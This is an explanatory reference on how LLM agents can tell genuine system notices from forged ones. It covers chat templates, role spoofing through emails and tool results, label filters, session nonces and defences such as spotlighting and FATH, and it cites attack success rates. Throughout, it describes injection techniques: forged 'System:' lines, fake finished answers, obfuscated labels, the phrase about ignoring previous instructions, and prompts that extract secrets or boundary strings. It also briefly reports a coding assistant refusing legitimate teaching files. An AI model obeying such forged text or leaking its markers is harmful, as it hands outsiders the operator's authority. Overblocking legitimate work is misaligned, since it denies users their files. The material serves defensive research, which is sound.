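# Telling genuine system messages from forged ones: format checks, session identifiers and the limits of labels such as "System:"

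## How control messages reach a language model and how they are forged

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. Companies build assistants and agents around such models. An assistant answers a person's messages, and an agent also calls tools, for example to read a mailbox or change a calendar entry. Ordinary software runs the tools, keeps the record of the conversation and gives the model its input. That input includes *control messages*, which the operator's software sends to direct or inform the model. The operator is whoever runs the application. Control messages include a standing instruction to answer in English, or a notice halfway through a job that a backup has finished.

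Control messages arrive in the same stream of text as web pages, emails and user input, so anyone who can add text to that stream can write something that looks like a control message. Systems therefore rely on *markers*, the parts of a message that a reader takes as signs of where it came from. The simplest marker is the label "System:" at the start of a line. Software can also attach a value that identifies the session, a cryptographic signature, or a reserved token, which is an entry in the model's vocabulary set aside for message boundaries or roles. Some of these markers are much harder to fake than others.

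### From a list of messages to one sequence of tokens

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content and a *role*, which is its assigned sender type: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. In an early document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) explained that the application sets the role and the model does not generate it. OpenAI also described the user role as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model, so "user" did not always mean that a person had typed the text.

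Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, just as a model without chat training does. A fixed set of rules, the *chat template*, therefore has to turn the list of messages into such a sequence. For each message in order, it typically writes the tokens that open the message and name its role, then the content, then a token that closes the message. After the last message, the template usually opens one more, with the assistant role, and the model's continuation from there is the reply. Without that final opening, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

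Templates differ from model to model, even when the models share a base. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from Mistral-7B. One format encloses each user message between a pair of instruction marks, while the other puts a tag with the role's name before every message. Either model performs much worse with the wrong format.

OpenAI's guide to its harmony format, which the open-weight gpt-oss models use, shows the complete sequence for a conversation in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Token 200006 opens a message, the role and other header information follow, token 200008 separates the header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The whole conversation is a single unbroken run of tokens. It begins with a system message that holds the current date and similar facts, followed by a developer message with the operator's instructions (what most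 people call the system prompt) and the list of tools. The user's question is next, followed by the model's reasoning, its call to a weather tool, and the tool's answer that it is sunny and 20 degrees. The tool's answer is also a message, with the name of the tool as its role. The sequence ends with the opening of a new assistant message.

OpenAI also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The tool result ranks lowest, yet in the weather example it comes right before the point where the model starts writing. Its low rank depends on a few tokens in the message header. A correctly configured tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, does not turn the text of an email into those reserved tokens, but models can still misjudge which role a passage belongs to.

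### Where control messages enter

Instructions that apply to a whole conversation usually go in the system prompt. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes it as a separate field that comes before all messages. This makes it awkward to add information that arrives later, because providers cache text the model has already processed, and a change at the beginning makes the cached text after it unusable.

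Anthropic therefore lets software append a message with the system role partway through a conversation. It suggests using these messages to report facts the application observes, such as files changing on disk, the user switching on automatic approval, or the remaining token budget falling below a threshold. A system message takes precedence over any user message it conflicts with, and a later system message takes precedence over earlier ones and over the system prompt. A convincing forgery would therefore take precedence over everything before it.

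Other software puts its notices elsewhere. Pydantic's library for building agents can add reminders to the end of the request, as part of the user's prompt. They are meant to counter what Pydantic calls instruction fade, a model's tendency to ignore its initial guidance after many tool calls. ConnectOnion's *system_reminder*, a plug-in for another agent library, writes the notice into a tool result. When the agent saves a program file, the tool reports success, and the plug-in adds a tagged sentence that recommends running the tests.

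| Route of the control message | Role the model receives | Whose other text has that role |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | system or developer | nobody's, if the operator keeps outside text out |
| Mid-session system message (Anthropic) | system | nobody's, on the same condition |
| Reminder at the end of the request (Pydantic) | user | the user's |
| Tagged reminder in a tool result (ConnectOnion) | tool | that of anyone whose email, page or file a tool returns |

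The condition in the upper rows matters in practice. Anthropic warns developers against putting raw tool output, retrieved documents or web content directly into a system message, because the text then acquires the operator's authority. An application that does this gives an attacker's text that authority without the attacker having to imitate anything. The bottom row has the opposite weakness, because the genuine notice shares its container with outside text and only the tag and wording distinguish it.

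### A notice and its double

The running example is an office agent that handles email, calendar and files for an employee. Its software inserts short notices into the text that the model reads, such as "System: [session 7f3a91] backup finished". Here 7f3a91 is a *session identifier*, a value that names one session, and the software repeats it in every notice until the session ends. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The mail tool returns several emails, and the body of one contains the line "System: [session ......] [request]", where the request is something the sender wants done. This line is inside a tool message in the token sequence, but its text can match a notice character for character.

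The sender of the email has attempted an indirect *prompt injection*. In a prompt injection, someone without authority over a model's input places text in it to change what the model does. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that classifies such attacks, calls an injection direct when the attacker writes in the user's own message and indirect when the text comes in through outside data such as documents and tool outputs.

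Whether a message is an attack depends heavily on where it came from and what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. That instruction is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only material to report on if the user asked for a summary. Similarly, an emailed request for the details of a stock-market flotation may be proper from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. A filter that only looks for suspicious wording will therefore miss some attacks and block some honest requests.

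The office email imitates a message from a sender with more authority than its real one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, use the term *role spoofing* for attacks in which outside text impersonates the user. Here the term also covers impersonation of the operator's software, and more generally any injection that makes the model mistake text for a message from a more trusted role. Damianakis and Psounis use a wider class, Structural Spoofing, for text in the trusted format of the conversation: false role tags, invented turns, counterfeit tool results, and tags that present a passage as a notice to the model. They put claims of authority in ordinary prose ("I am your administrator") in a separate class, Social Engineering. Attackers often mix the methods. The most common pairing that Damianakis and Psounis report, with 1,633 records,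 combines structural spoofing with manipulation of the instruction itself, such as a plain command or an order to disregard earlier instructions.

### Three forgers

How good the imitation can be depends on what the forger has seen.

An outsider writes a web page, an email or a shared file and waits for an agent to read it, but sees nothing of the session. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows what kind of application is running but not the exact text of its system prompt, which describes most outsiders fairly well. Outsiders may well know the general form of the notices, since makers of agent software publish it. ConnectOnion, for example, prints its tag in its public documentation. Outsiders do not know anything the software generated for the particular session, such as the value 7f3a91.

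A user can forge a control message by typing it in their own turn. The agent already follows the user's instructions, but only within the operator's restrictions, and a false notice that some approval is no longer necessary might lift one of those restrictions. Users also see more than outsiders. If the application displays its notices, or if the user can get the model to repeat them, the user can copy the whole line, including the identifier.

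The third forger has read an earlier transcript, perhaps in a log file, a support ticket or a conversation that a colleague passed on, and so knows the label, punctuation and usual phrasing of the notices, as well as the identifier used at the time. If the software has since started a new session with a new identifier, the old one is useless and may even expose the forgery. If the session is still running, a copied line matches a genuine one exactly. Like the others, this forger still needs a way to get the line to the model, through an email or a user's turn.

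All of them write text inside a message whose role the software has already set. Someone who can write the list of messages itself can do much more. *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that an agent treats its message history as trusted input. If an application builds that history from data that a caller can shape, the caller can insert a tool result that no tool returned. In the Python version, a forged tool call at the end of the history makes the agent run the tool immediately, without calling the model first, so a marker in the text can't prevent it. Strands Agents prefers that applications build the history only from their own records.

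Many of the figures in this field come from two test suites in which the attacker is an outsider. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and online banking. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, in which the attacker's text sits in data that the tools return. The agent plans and calls its tools as in real use, and code then checks the state of the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

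*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. In each case, the agent receives a single ready-made tool response containing the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool and, where the aim is to steal data, also sends the data out. Every case has a base version and an enhanced version, which opens with a fixed phrase about ignoring all previous instructions.

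Both groups report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues also considered attackers with different amounts of knowledge, such as the user's name or the agent's tools, and found that this information made the 2024 attacks only marginally more successful. That finding does not carry over to session identifiers, because a program can use an identifier to determine whether to accept a message at all, while a name makes a false message more plausible.

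### Two places to check a marker

A *validator* is ordinary program code that checks a message's format or marker before the model reads it. It applies exact rules, so the same input always gets the same result. Anthropic's interface includes a limited validator that allows a mid-session system message containing text only in certain positions, such as directly after the user message that delivers a tool's results. If software places the system message between a tool call and its result, the interface returns an error and the model never receives the request. This rule covers only position, so a correctly placed system message passes even if a developer has pasted a stranger's email into it.

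The model, by contrast, interprets text statistically. Its training makes it more likely to follow some passages than others, and the label, wording, position and surrounding conversation can all affect whether it follows a given passage. Anthropic reports that training Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist injections through tool results has a side effect. These models sometimes disregard a genuine system message that comes directly after a tool's output, as if an outsider had written it, even though the validator accepts the message in that position. For a user's follow-up request, Anthropic advises developers to put the text in the user's turn instead.

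A checker can accept a forged message or reject a genuine one, and a change that reduces one error may increase the other. A validator makes these errors when its rules are badly written or missing. In the office example, rules about the position of system messages don't catch the forged line, because it is part of an email that is correctly placed in a tool message. The operator would need another rule for the contents of tool results. Without one, the model has to judge on its own whether the line is genuine.

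### A measure for every marker

One number expresses how much a marker contributes to that judgement. Take the probability that a genuine message carries the marker and divide it by the probability that a forged message does:

factor = P(marker | genuine) / P(marker | forged)

Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio. The odds that a message is genuine, given the marker, equal the odds before looking at the marker multiplied by this factor. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The figures that follow are made up for illustration in this reference and do not come from any experiment.

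Suppose every genuine notice of the office agent begins with "System:", and 90% of forgers copy the label. Seeing the label multiplies the odds that a notice is genuine by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. If the notice was equally likely to be genuine or forged before the label was considered, the probability that it is genuine rises from 50% to only about 53%. Now suppose the software adds a value to every genuine notice that only one forger in a million can produce. Seeing that value multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.000001, or one million, so even odds become a million to one that the notice is genuine.

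The starting odds also matter. Nearly all lines that look like notices in the body of an email are false. If one in a thousand is genuine, because an employee forwarded a real notice, the label leaves the probability that a given line is genuine at about 0.1%, while the one-in-a-million value raises it to 99.9%.

The plain label is more useful as evidence when it is missing. Suppose the software omits the label from 1% of genuine notices and forgers omit it from 10% of theirs. Finding the label still multiplies the odds that a message is genuine by only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, while its absence multiplies them by 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1, a tenfold fall. Checking for the label therefore catches the tenth of forgeries that lack it but does little against the rest.

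A marker's factor is the probability that a genuine message carries it divided by the probability that a forged one does, and it depends on who is forging. The identifier 7f3a91 may be strong evidence against an outsider, who has to guess it, but its factor is 1 against a user who can see the notices on the screen. For a mixed population, the probability that a forged message carries the identifier is an average that depends mostly on the best-informed forgers. Suppose 99% of forgers have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the identifier and 1% have read it in a transcript of the current session. A forged message then carries it with a probability of just over 0.01, so the factor is about 100 instead of a million, and it would stay at about 100 even if the identifier were longer.

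## The case for checking labels and message format

An operator has good reasons to check labels and formats, even though a plain label is weak evidence once most forgers copy it. One is that a validator only compares characters and field names, which takes far less computing than running a language model. The operator can also add a validator without retraining anything. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, measured a complete defence for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. It combines a library of text patterns with a trained classifier, a ranking of sources by trust and a check on the model's output. Together, these added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds, only part of which came from the pattern library.

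Because a validator's rules are exact, a programmer can write a test for each one and rerun them all after every change. Other people can audit the rules too. The published Rust package aidaemon, for example, removes text that matches a list of patterns from tool outputs and web pages before it reaches a model. One pattern covers bracketed labels that begin with words such as "SYSTEM" or "ADMIN", in upper or lower case. Anyone can check whether "[admin]" gets through by reading that line of code, but a model has no such line to read.

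Some false system notices are accidental. Suppose the IT department mails all staff the line "System: backup failed, restart the job", and the office agent acts on it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls this accidental prompt injection, in which a model acts on text that somebody wrote for a human reader. The paper compares prompt injection with a problem in early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. Engineers moved the control tones to frequencies that speech does not reach, and conversations stopped interfering with the switching, but callers who deliberately imitated the tones could still make free long-distance calls. Checking labels similarly works well on accidents, where nobody is trying to get round the rule, but is weak against deliberate imitation.

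### Checking the office email

Suppose the office agent's software builds every notice from the label, the session identifier and an event from a fixed list, such as "backup finished" or "file changed". The mail tool has just returned the email that contains the line "System: [session ......] [request]". A validator can apply four rules.

The channel rule checks how the text arrived. The software accepts notices only from one of its own components, and no email passes through that component. The mail tool's output goes into a message with the tool role. The sender controls every character of the email but not the function that delivers it, so the code can rule out the forged line as a notice. If the program itself acts on notices, for example by switching on automatic approval, the forged line cannot trigger that action.

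The position rule resembles Anthropic's rule for mid-conversation system messages. The sender cannot influence position either, because the software decides the order of the messages. A rule about lines within a message is much weaker. If a notice only has to stand on its own line, the sender can satisfy the rule by adding a line break.

The field rule requires the label, an identifier of the right length and an event from the list. The forged line fails if its request is not on the list, but a sender who has seen the list can write "backup finished" and pass. The rule is more useful on the software's own channel, where the closed list of events blocks a stranger's email that a developer has pasted into a notice. Any free-text field remains a weak point. A "file changed" notice, for example, has to name the file, and an outsider may have chosen the name. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues,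 2026), a test suite for agents that work through a command line, plants instructions in file names as well as in file contents, settings, terminal output and archives.

The fourth rule is necessary because the model still reads the email as part of the tool result, even after the code has established that the line is not a notice. The code therefore also searches outside text for reserved labels and strips or rewrites them, for example by turning "System:" into "[label quoted in an email]". The code may fail to recognise a label, because the sender chooses how to write it.

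| Rule | What the code checks | Can the sender of the email choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | which part of the software delivered the text | no |
| Message position | where the message stands in the conversation | no |
| Fields | whether the text has the expected parts and values | yes |
| Reserved labels | whether outside text contains "System:" or a listed variant | yes |

The channel rule still depends on software that sorts text correctly. It failed when OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant, promoted the contents of wake-up requests into its trusted "System:" channel, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026). People can also carry text across channels. If the employee copies the email into the chat window and asks what it means, the forged line arrives with the user role, which correctly identifies who delivered the text but not who wrote it. OpenClaw's documentation warns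 that web pages, emails and pasted logs can contain hostile instructions even when only the owner can message the assistant.

### Why a label is easy to copy

The label "System:" is public, and even a forger who has never seen a genuine notice can guess it. The same label opens every notice in every session, often for every customer of the same product, so a forger who sees it once can keep using it. Copying it means typing seven characters, which takes no secret and no computing power, and the forger loses nothing if the attempt fails.

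An operator cannot fix this by enforcing the label more strictly. Every genuine notice would then carry the label, but forgers could still copy it, so the label's factor would still fall towards 1 as more of them learned it. Telling the model to obey every line that begins with "System:" makes matters worse, because the model then treats a forged line as having the operator's authority.

Replacing "System:" with an obscure word helps only until attackers learn it. Hines and colleagues advise defenders to assume that an attacker has seen the entire system prompt, including any description of the marks it uses.

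### Why copies are hard to block

Forgers can copy a label, so one defence is to remove it from everything that comes from outside, but the filter has to list every variant that the model would treat as a label. In a support thread titled *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, an OpenClaw user who had traced suspicious messages to forwarded email asked whether to remove "[System]" patterns from outside content.

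Damianakis and Psounis divide their Structural Spoofing class into five techniques with 14 recognisable forms, each documented in at least one public source.

| What the text imitates | Number of forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and boundaries in plain text | 2 | a role label; a line that marks the supposed end of the email |
| Tokens of the chat template | 2 | a message-opening token; an end-of-turn token |
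| Containers for data or markup | 3 | program settings; a tagged notice; a metadata field |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | 4 | a finished answer from the assistant; an earlier agreement |
| Results from tools | 3 | a returned value; an error message; a retrieved source |

A rule against "System:" at the start of a line covers part of one form. The taxonomy puts changes of spelling in a separate class, Obfuscation, and lists seven that alter single characters or the shapes of words. They include digits in place of letters, spaces inside words, look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters. Applying seven respellings to 14 forms gives 98 combinations, though not every pair makes sense, and a forger can also change the wording or the language. Even without respelling, a pattern that begins with an opening bracket does not match a line that begins with "System:".

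Attackers use this freedom. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from existing benchmarks and found structural spoofing in 35% of them and obfuscation in 5%. They also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people kept revising their attacks against a defended email assistant, and found structural spoofing in 76% and obfuscation in 69%. These figures show how often people tried each technique, not how often it worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this and one other contest achieved their aim. The figures suggest that a filter tuned on benchmark attacks will meet far more disguised labels in use than in testing.

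Models also treat some characters as boundaries that a program would not. In JSON, a common format for structured data, a quotation mark ends a piece of text unless a backslash precedes it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that put backslashed quotation marks into fields that hold outside data. A program reads these marks as ordinary text, but the models returned the attacker's data as the value of a different field in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. The paper also tests removing quotes and brackets from the outside data, but legitimate data needs those characters too.

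Honest text can contain the label as well. A colleague might report a bug with the words "the agent stops after System: [session 7f3a91] backup finished". If the filter deletes the quoted line, the report loses its evidence, and if it rejects the whole email, the employee's summary leaves out a real problem. *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the software company Sourcegraph, describes a similar case. A user studying language models with a coding assistant complains that it refuses files from a teaching project because they contain the special tokens the project explains. One reply calls the block a deliberate guard against prompt injection. Atomic Object's *Your AI "Guardrails" Are Just Suggestions* reports that the blogging software WordPress at first refused to save a post about dangerous database commands because it quoted some.

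Because attacks are rare, such errors can outnumber the attacks caught. The layered system of Ahmed and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. Suppose an office receives 100,000 emails, 100 of them forged, and a filter with that error rate catches all 100. It also flags about 4,800 of the 99,900 harmless emails, so only about one flagged email in 49 is an attack. A narrow rule against one exact label would flag far fewer harmless emails, but it would miss every disguised label.

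Rewriting a label does less damage than deleting it. Another reply in the Sourcegraph thread proposes replacing special tokens with safe equivalents, as web software does with characters that have a special meaning in web pages. The bug report then stays readable, and the software can keep the original for the employee. A program that deletes labels must repeat the search until it finds none, because removing one can join the text on either side into another. The Strands Agents documentation gives the same advice for forged tool calls at the end of a message history, where removing one message may leave another forged call at the end. It adds that this only stops forged calls from running directly, and that injected text elsewhere in the history still reaches the model.

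### Early hopes for labels, and the tests

In early March 2023 OpenAI released the ChatGPT API together with ChatML, a markup language for conversations (Rickard, 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). Every ChatML message has a header that names its source. OpenAI expected this to let the model tell the developer's instructions from the user's, and saw an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", according to a copy of its documentation preserved by the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023, *openai's chat markup language*). OpenAI described the version written as one plain string as unsafe, because a user could type the markup. It also acknowledged that it had trained its models on only a few system messages so far and that they gave much more weight to examples in user messages, so even a genuine system label had a limited effect at the time.

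A few weeks later, a training course presented in partnership with OpenAI recommended a simpler version of the idea, which was to put marks around the untrusted text and ask the model to summarise what was between them. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, tried this on a ChatGPT model. The course's own example worked, but when he put a copy of the mark into the untrusted text, followed by a new request, the model carried out the request. He granted that software could strip such copies or use random marks, but he then got the same result without any marks in the untrusted text, using what looked like a finished summary followed by another task. Damianakis and Psounis classify a fake finished answer as structural spoofing, so a filter that looks only for marks misses a forgery of the same general kind. Willison's trials were single demonstrations on a 2023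 model and give no success rates, but one success is enough to refute the claim that marks alone prevent prompt injection.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft measured the rates a year later. They generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained nothing but the keyword. Without any defence, about 60% of the attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded. A warning in the system prompt had almost no effect. Combining the warning with fixed marks at the start and end of the document cut the rate by about half.

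The documents were all variations on one simple attack, so this halving shows how marks perform against forgers who have not adapted to them. Hines and colleagues recommend against the method because a forger who learns the marks can write them too. Datamarking, which replaces every space in the outside text with a chosen character, worked better. It cut the rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 3.1% on summaries. Encoding the whole document cut it to 0%, but this older model then handled ordinary tasks much worse.

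It is less clear why marks spread through a text work so well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a variant that inserts a mark every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of an email. The variant worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. On that explanation, the model can fall for fewer attacks without recognizing that the text comes from outside, because it no longer reads those phrases as before.

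Later tests of marks around whole passages are discouraging. *ObliInjection* (2025), an attack on systems that combine text from several sources, succeeded in an average of 96.3% of attempts across seven models, even though marks separated the sources. Written instructions have worked better with newer models than they did in 2023. In a stress test by Nguyen and colleagues, adding defensive instructions to the prompt reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, while ready-made safety classifiers left it at about 44%. The instructions reduced some models' usefulness more than others', and none of the five defences in the study was robust by itself.

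### What label checks are good for

Some of these weaknesses disappear when a program reads the label instead of a model. Suppose an agent puts its genuine reminders into tool results, as ConnectOnion's plug-in does. If the code removes every exact copy of the reminder tag from the outside text before adding its own reminder, any exact tag in the finished message must come from the software. A program that looks for exactly that tag can then rely on it, even though the tag is public. The removal has to come first because a later search would find genuine and forged tags together. Hines and colleagues suggest marking text with a character from a range that Unicode, the standard list of characters, leaves without a fixed meaning. Ordinary text hardly ever contains such a character, so software can remove it from an email with little risk to honest content. The model may still accept a near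 copy that the search missed, so the program should make any decision with serious consequences.

A label check can also flag suspicious emails without blocking them. Few ordinary emails contain "System: [session" at the start of a line, and the software can log each one that does, with its sender and time of arrival. This catches outsiders who copied the published format without trying to disguise it, and if a flagged email turns out to be a bug report, the employee still receives it. On the notice channel, a missing label or an unknown event usually means a fault in the operator's own software. The validator can stop that notice before the model acts on it and report which field failed.

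## The case for session identifiers and other unguessable markers

Forgers can copy "System:" because they know it in advance. An operator can make notices harder to forge by having the software generate a random value at the start of each session and attach it to every notice. The system prompt gives the value and the rule that a line with it is a notice and a line without it is ordinary data, however official it looks. The sender of the office email can still write "System:", but must omit the value or guess it.

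Checking for the current session identifier avoids two problems of label filters. Respelling the label doesn't help a forger, because the check depends only on whether one known value is present. The check also leaves legitimate text intact. A system notice quoted in a colleague's bug report carries an expired identifier, so the agent reads it as data.

### A session's name and a secret

The identifier 7f3a91 in the office example names a session. Programs use such identifiers to find the right record, so they write them into log files, error reports, support tickets and sometimes links, none of which are designed to keep secrets. A longer identifier is harder to guess, but it still appears in the same places. A *nonce*, a random value that software generates for a single session or message, can help prove where a notice came from, but only if the software keeps it out of everything a forger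 might read.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) describes software that encloses a user's text between two separators. A forger who knew the closing separator could end the passage early, so for every request the software combines the time in nanoseconds, the session identifier and a nonce of 16 random bytes. It puts them through a hash function, a fixed computation that turns any input into a short string that looks random, and keeps 24 characters of the result. The session identifier is also random, but it stays the same between requests, so only the nonce keeps the next separator unpredictable to outsiders.

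Anyone who finds all three inputs in a log can recompute the separator. Dorzhiev and Liu acknowledge this and recommend that real products use a computation that also needs a secret key.

### How long the value has to be

If the software picks every possible value with equal probability, a forger's chance of success is the number of different guesses divided by the number of possible values. Six characters, each one of 26 letters or 10 digits, give 36 to the sixth power, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. A thousand guesses then have about a 5 in 10 million chance of success. Four hexadecimal characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, give only 65,536 values, so a thousand guesses have about a 1.5% chance.

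| Random value | Possible values | Chance that 1,000 guesses include it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hexadecimal characters | 65,536 | 1 in 66 |
| 6 hexadecimal characters, such as 7f3a91 | 16.8 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| 6 characters from 36 | 2.2 billion | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 8 hexadecimal characters | 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 million |
| 24 hexadecimal characters | about 8 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 8 × 10²⁵ |

A sender can easily make a thousand guesses, because one email can contain a thousand forged lines, each with a different value. Software can hold back any email with more than a few lines that look like notices, but the sender can also write to many companies. If 10,000 office agents each receive a thousand guesses at a value of four hexadecimal characters, about 150 of them would read a line with the right value. If the value instead has six characters, each drawn from a set of 36, the chance that even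 one agent would read the right value is below 0.5%.

Changing the value after every notice hardly reduces a forger's chance of guessing it. With four hexadecimal characters, a forger who makes a thousand guesses has a 1.53% chance of guessing a fixed value and a 1.51% chance of guessing one that changes after each guess. These figures assume the values are random. If the software counts upwards instead, a forger who sees number 12 can predict number 13, however many digits the counter has.

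### How the value gets out

When a marker has six or more characters, leaks are a bigger danger than guesses. The model has to read the marker to apply the rule, and it can repeat anything it has read. One of the attack texts that Dorzhiev and Liu tested told the model to repeat the boundary strings. The model did so in all 30 attempts, whether the strings came from a fixed pool or were new for the request.

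An instruction to keep the value secret is weak protection. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, and one of its transcripts shows how such a leak can happen. A user asked MiniMax-M1 to repeat its system message. The model refused, saying that the message contained a code it had to protect, but included the code in its explanation.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets into a system prompt. A second model then attacked it in rounds of ten attempts, with revisions after each round. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also disclosed them, but took up to 300 rounds. In a separate trial on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, explicit rules against revealing credentials prevented disclosure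 until round 49.

Ordinary code did better in a test by Deep and colleagues, who added a program that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences. Their scoring also looked for the exact secrets, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the program without being counted as a leak. The method still suits a nonce, because the office agent's software knows the current value and can search every reply, outgoing email and tool call for it. If it finds the value, the software can remove it and switch to a new one.

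*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts verbatim copies, near-verbatim copies and paraphrases as leaks, and allows for an attacker who needs several queries. A forger can't use a paraphrase of a nonce but can use a near copy. If five of the six characters are right and the forger doesn't know which one is wrong, at most 216 candidates remain, few enough to fit in one email.

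A leaked nonce matters only if it reaches someone who can still use it. If an agent prints the nonce in an employee's chat window, a stranger who emailed the agent can use it only if the agent includes it in a reply before the session ends.

A secret format that never changes is worse than a nonce generated for each session. A forger can learn the format in one session and use it against every other customer, but a nonce from the forger's own session won't work in anyone else's. Woohyuk Choi, who co-wrote *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, told the security news site The Hacker News that his team got versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to reveal, over several turns of conversation, the hidden formats in which providers pass tool results to their models. Choi added that a company's small models tend to share the format of its large ones and are easier to break.

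### One value per session or one per notice

An agent that works for a whole day may show the same session nonce in dozens of notices, and a forger who sees any one of them can copy the nonce into fake notices for the rest of the day.

| What the forger has | One value for the whole session | A new value for every notice |
|---|---|---|
| Only guesses | almost certain failure | almost certain failure |
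| A transcript of a finished session | an expired value | expired values |
| A notice from the session still running | a valid value until the session ends | a used value, which a validator can refuse |

A validator can easily check a new value for every notice. It keeps a list of the values the software has issued and crosses off each one when it arrives, which also stops a copied notice from working twice. A model has no such list and has to find the expected value in its input. If the system prompt contains the next fifty values, anyone who gets the model to repeat the prompt learns all fifty. The software could instead rebuild the whole prompt for each request and put one new value on all the genuine notices in it, but each change makes cached text unusable.

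Dorzhiev and Liu compared new separators with reused ones. The older method picks a pair from a fixed pool of 84, and in 100 runs it used one pair eight times. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that combined disguised spelling with a show of urgency succeeded 88 times out of 100 with separators from the pool and 38 times with new ones. The success rate of an attack split into several pieces fell from 87% to 13%, with 30 runs for each type of separator. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the disguised attack's successes fell only from 45 to 38 out of 100, a difference that chance could explain.

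These gains are probably weak evidence of protection against leaks. The attack texts were fixed in advance, and no separator leaked in any run of the disguised attack, so no attacker was using a separator from an earlier request. Part of the improvement may come from layout, since the new separators all share one and the pool contains many. The method protects against leaks by design, because each separator works for only one request and is useless in the next. It takes only 2.7 microseconds per request, and a model acting as judge found no loss of quality in the answers to 100 harmless requests.

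### When the model does not apply the rule

A secret marker helps only if the reader checks it against the correct value. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple defence that encloses outside text between random strings. Against an attack that combined several known tricks, the strings made almost no difference to a small Llama 3 model. Depending on the attacker's goal, 62% to 93% of attacks succeeded with the strings and 60% to 98% without them. The paper also tested attackers who knew the method but not the strings, and who forged boundaries using random strings of their own. On GPT-3.5, 69% to 100% of these attacks succeeded, although a program that compared the strings would have rejected every false boundary.

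FATH, short for Formatting Authentication with Hash-based Tags, was an early attempt to let a program do the final check. For each query, the software computes five new tags with a keyed hash function. One tag encloses the user's instruction and another encloses the outside text. The prompt tells the model to answer every instruction it finds, including injected ones, and to put its reasoning inside the third tag, its answer to the user inside the fourth and its answer to anything else inside the fifth. Worked examples show the model how to do this with clean and with injected input. A program then extracts the text inside the fourth tag and discards the rest.

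The sorting is meant to avoid a conflict between instructions. Earlier defences added an instruction to ignore additional instructions, while attackers added one to ignore previous instructions, and the model had to choose between them. Under FATH, the model can answer both the user's instructions and the injected ones, and the program discards the injected answer.

FATH kept the success rate of five standard kinds of attack at or below 10% on Llama 3 and 2% on GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues also tested it on 510 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker tries to cause direct harm. Nearly all of these attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with FATH. The researchers then designed attacks that assumed the attacker knew the method. These attacks used invented tags of the right kind and asked the model to put the injected answer in the authorized place. None succeeded on GPT-3.5,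 but 26% to 34% did on Llama 3.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of FATH to see which ones mattered. Tailored attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the secret tags and 34% to 56% of the time without the sorting instructions, so the instructions contributed more than the tags on this model. FATH also lowered the average score of Llama 3's answers, which a model graded from 1 to 10, from 8.31 without any defence to 6.73. Developers also had to write a separate prompt for each kind of application.

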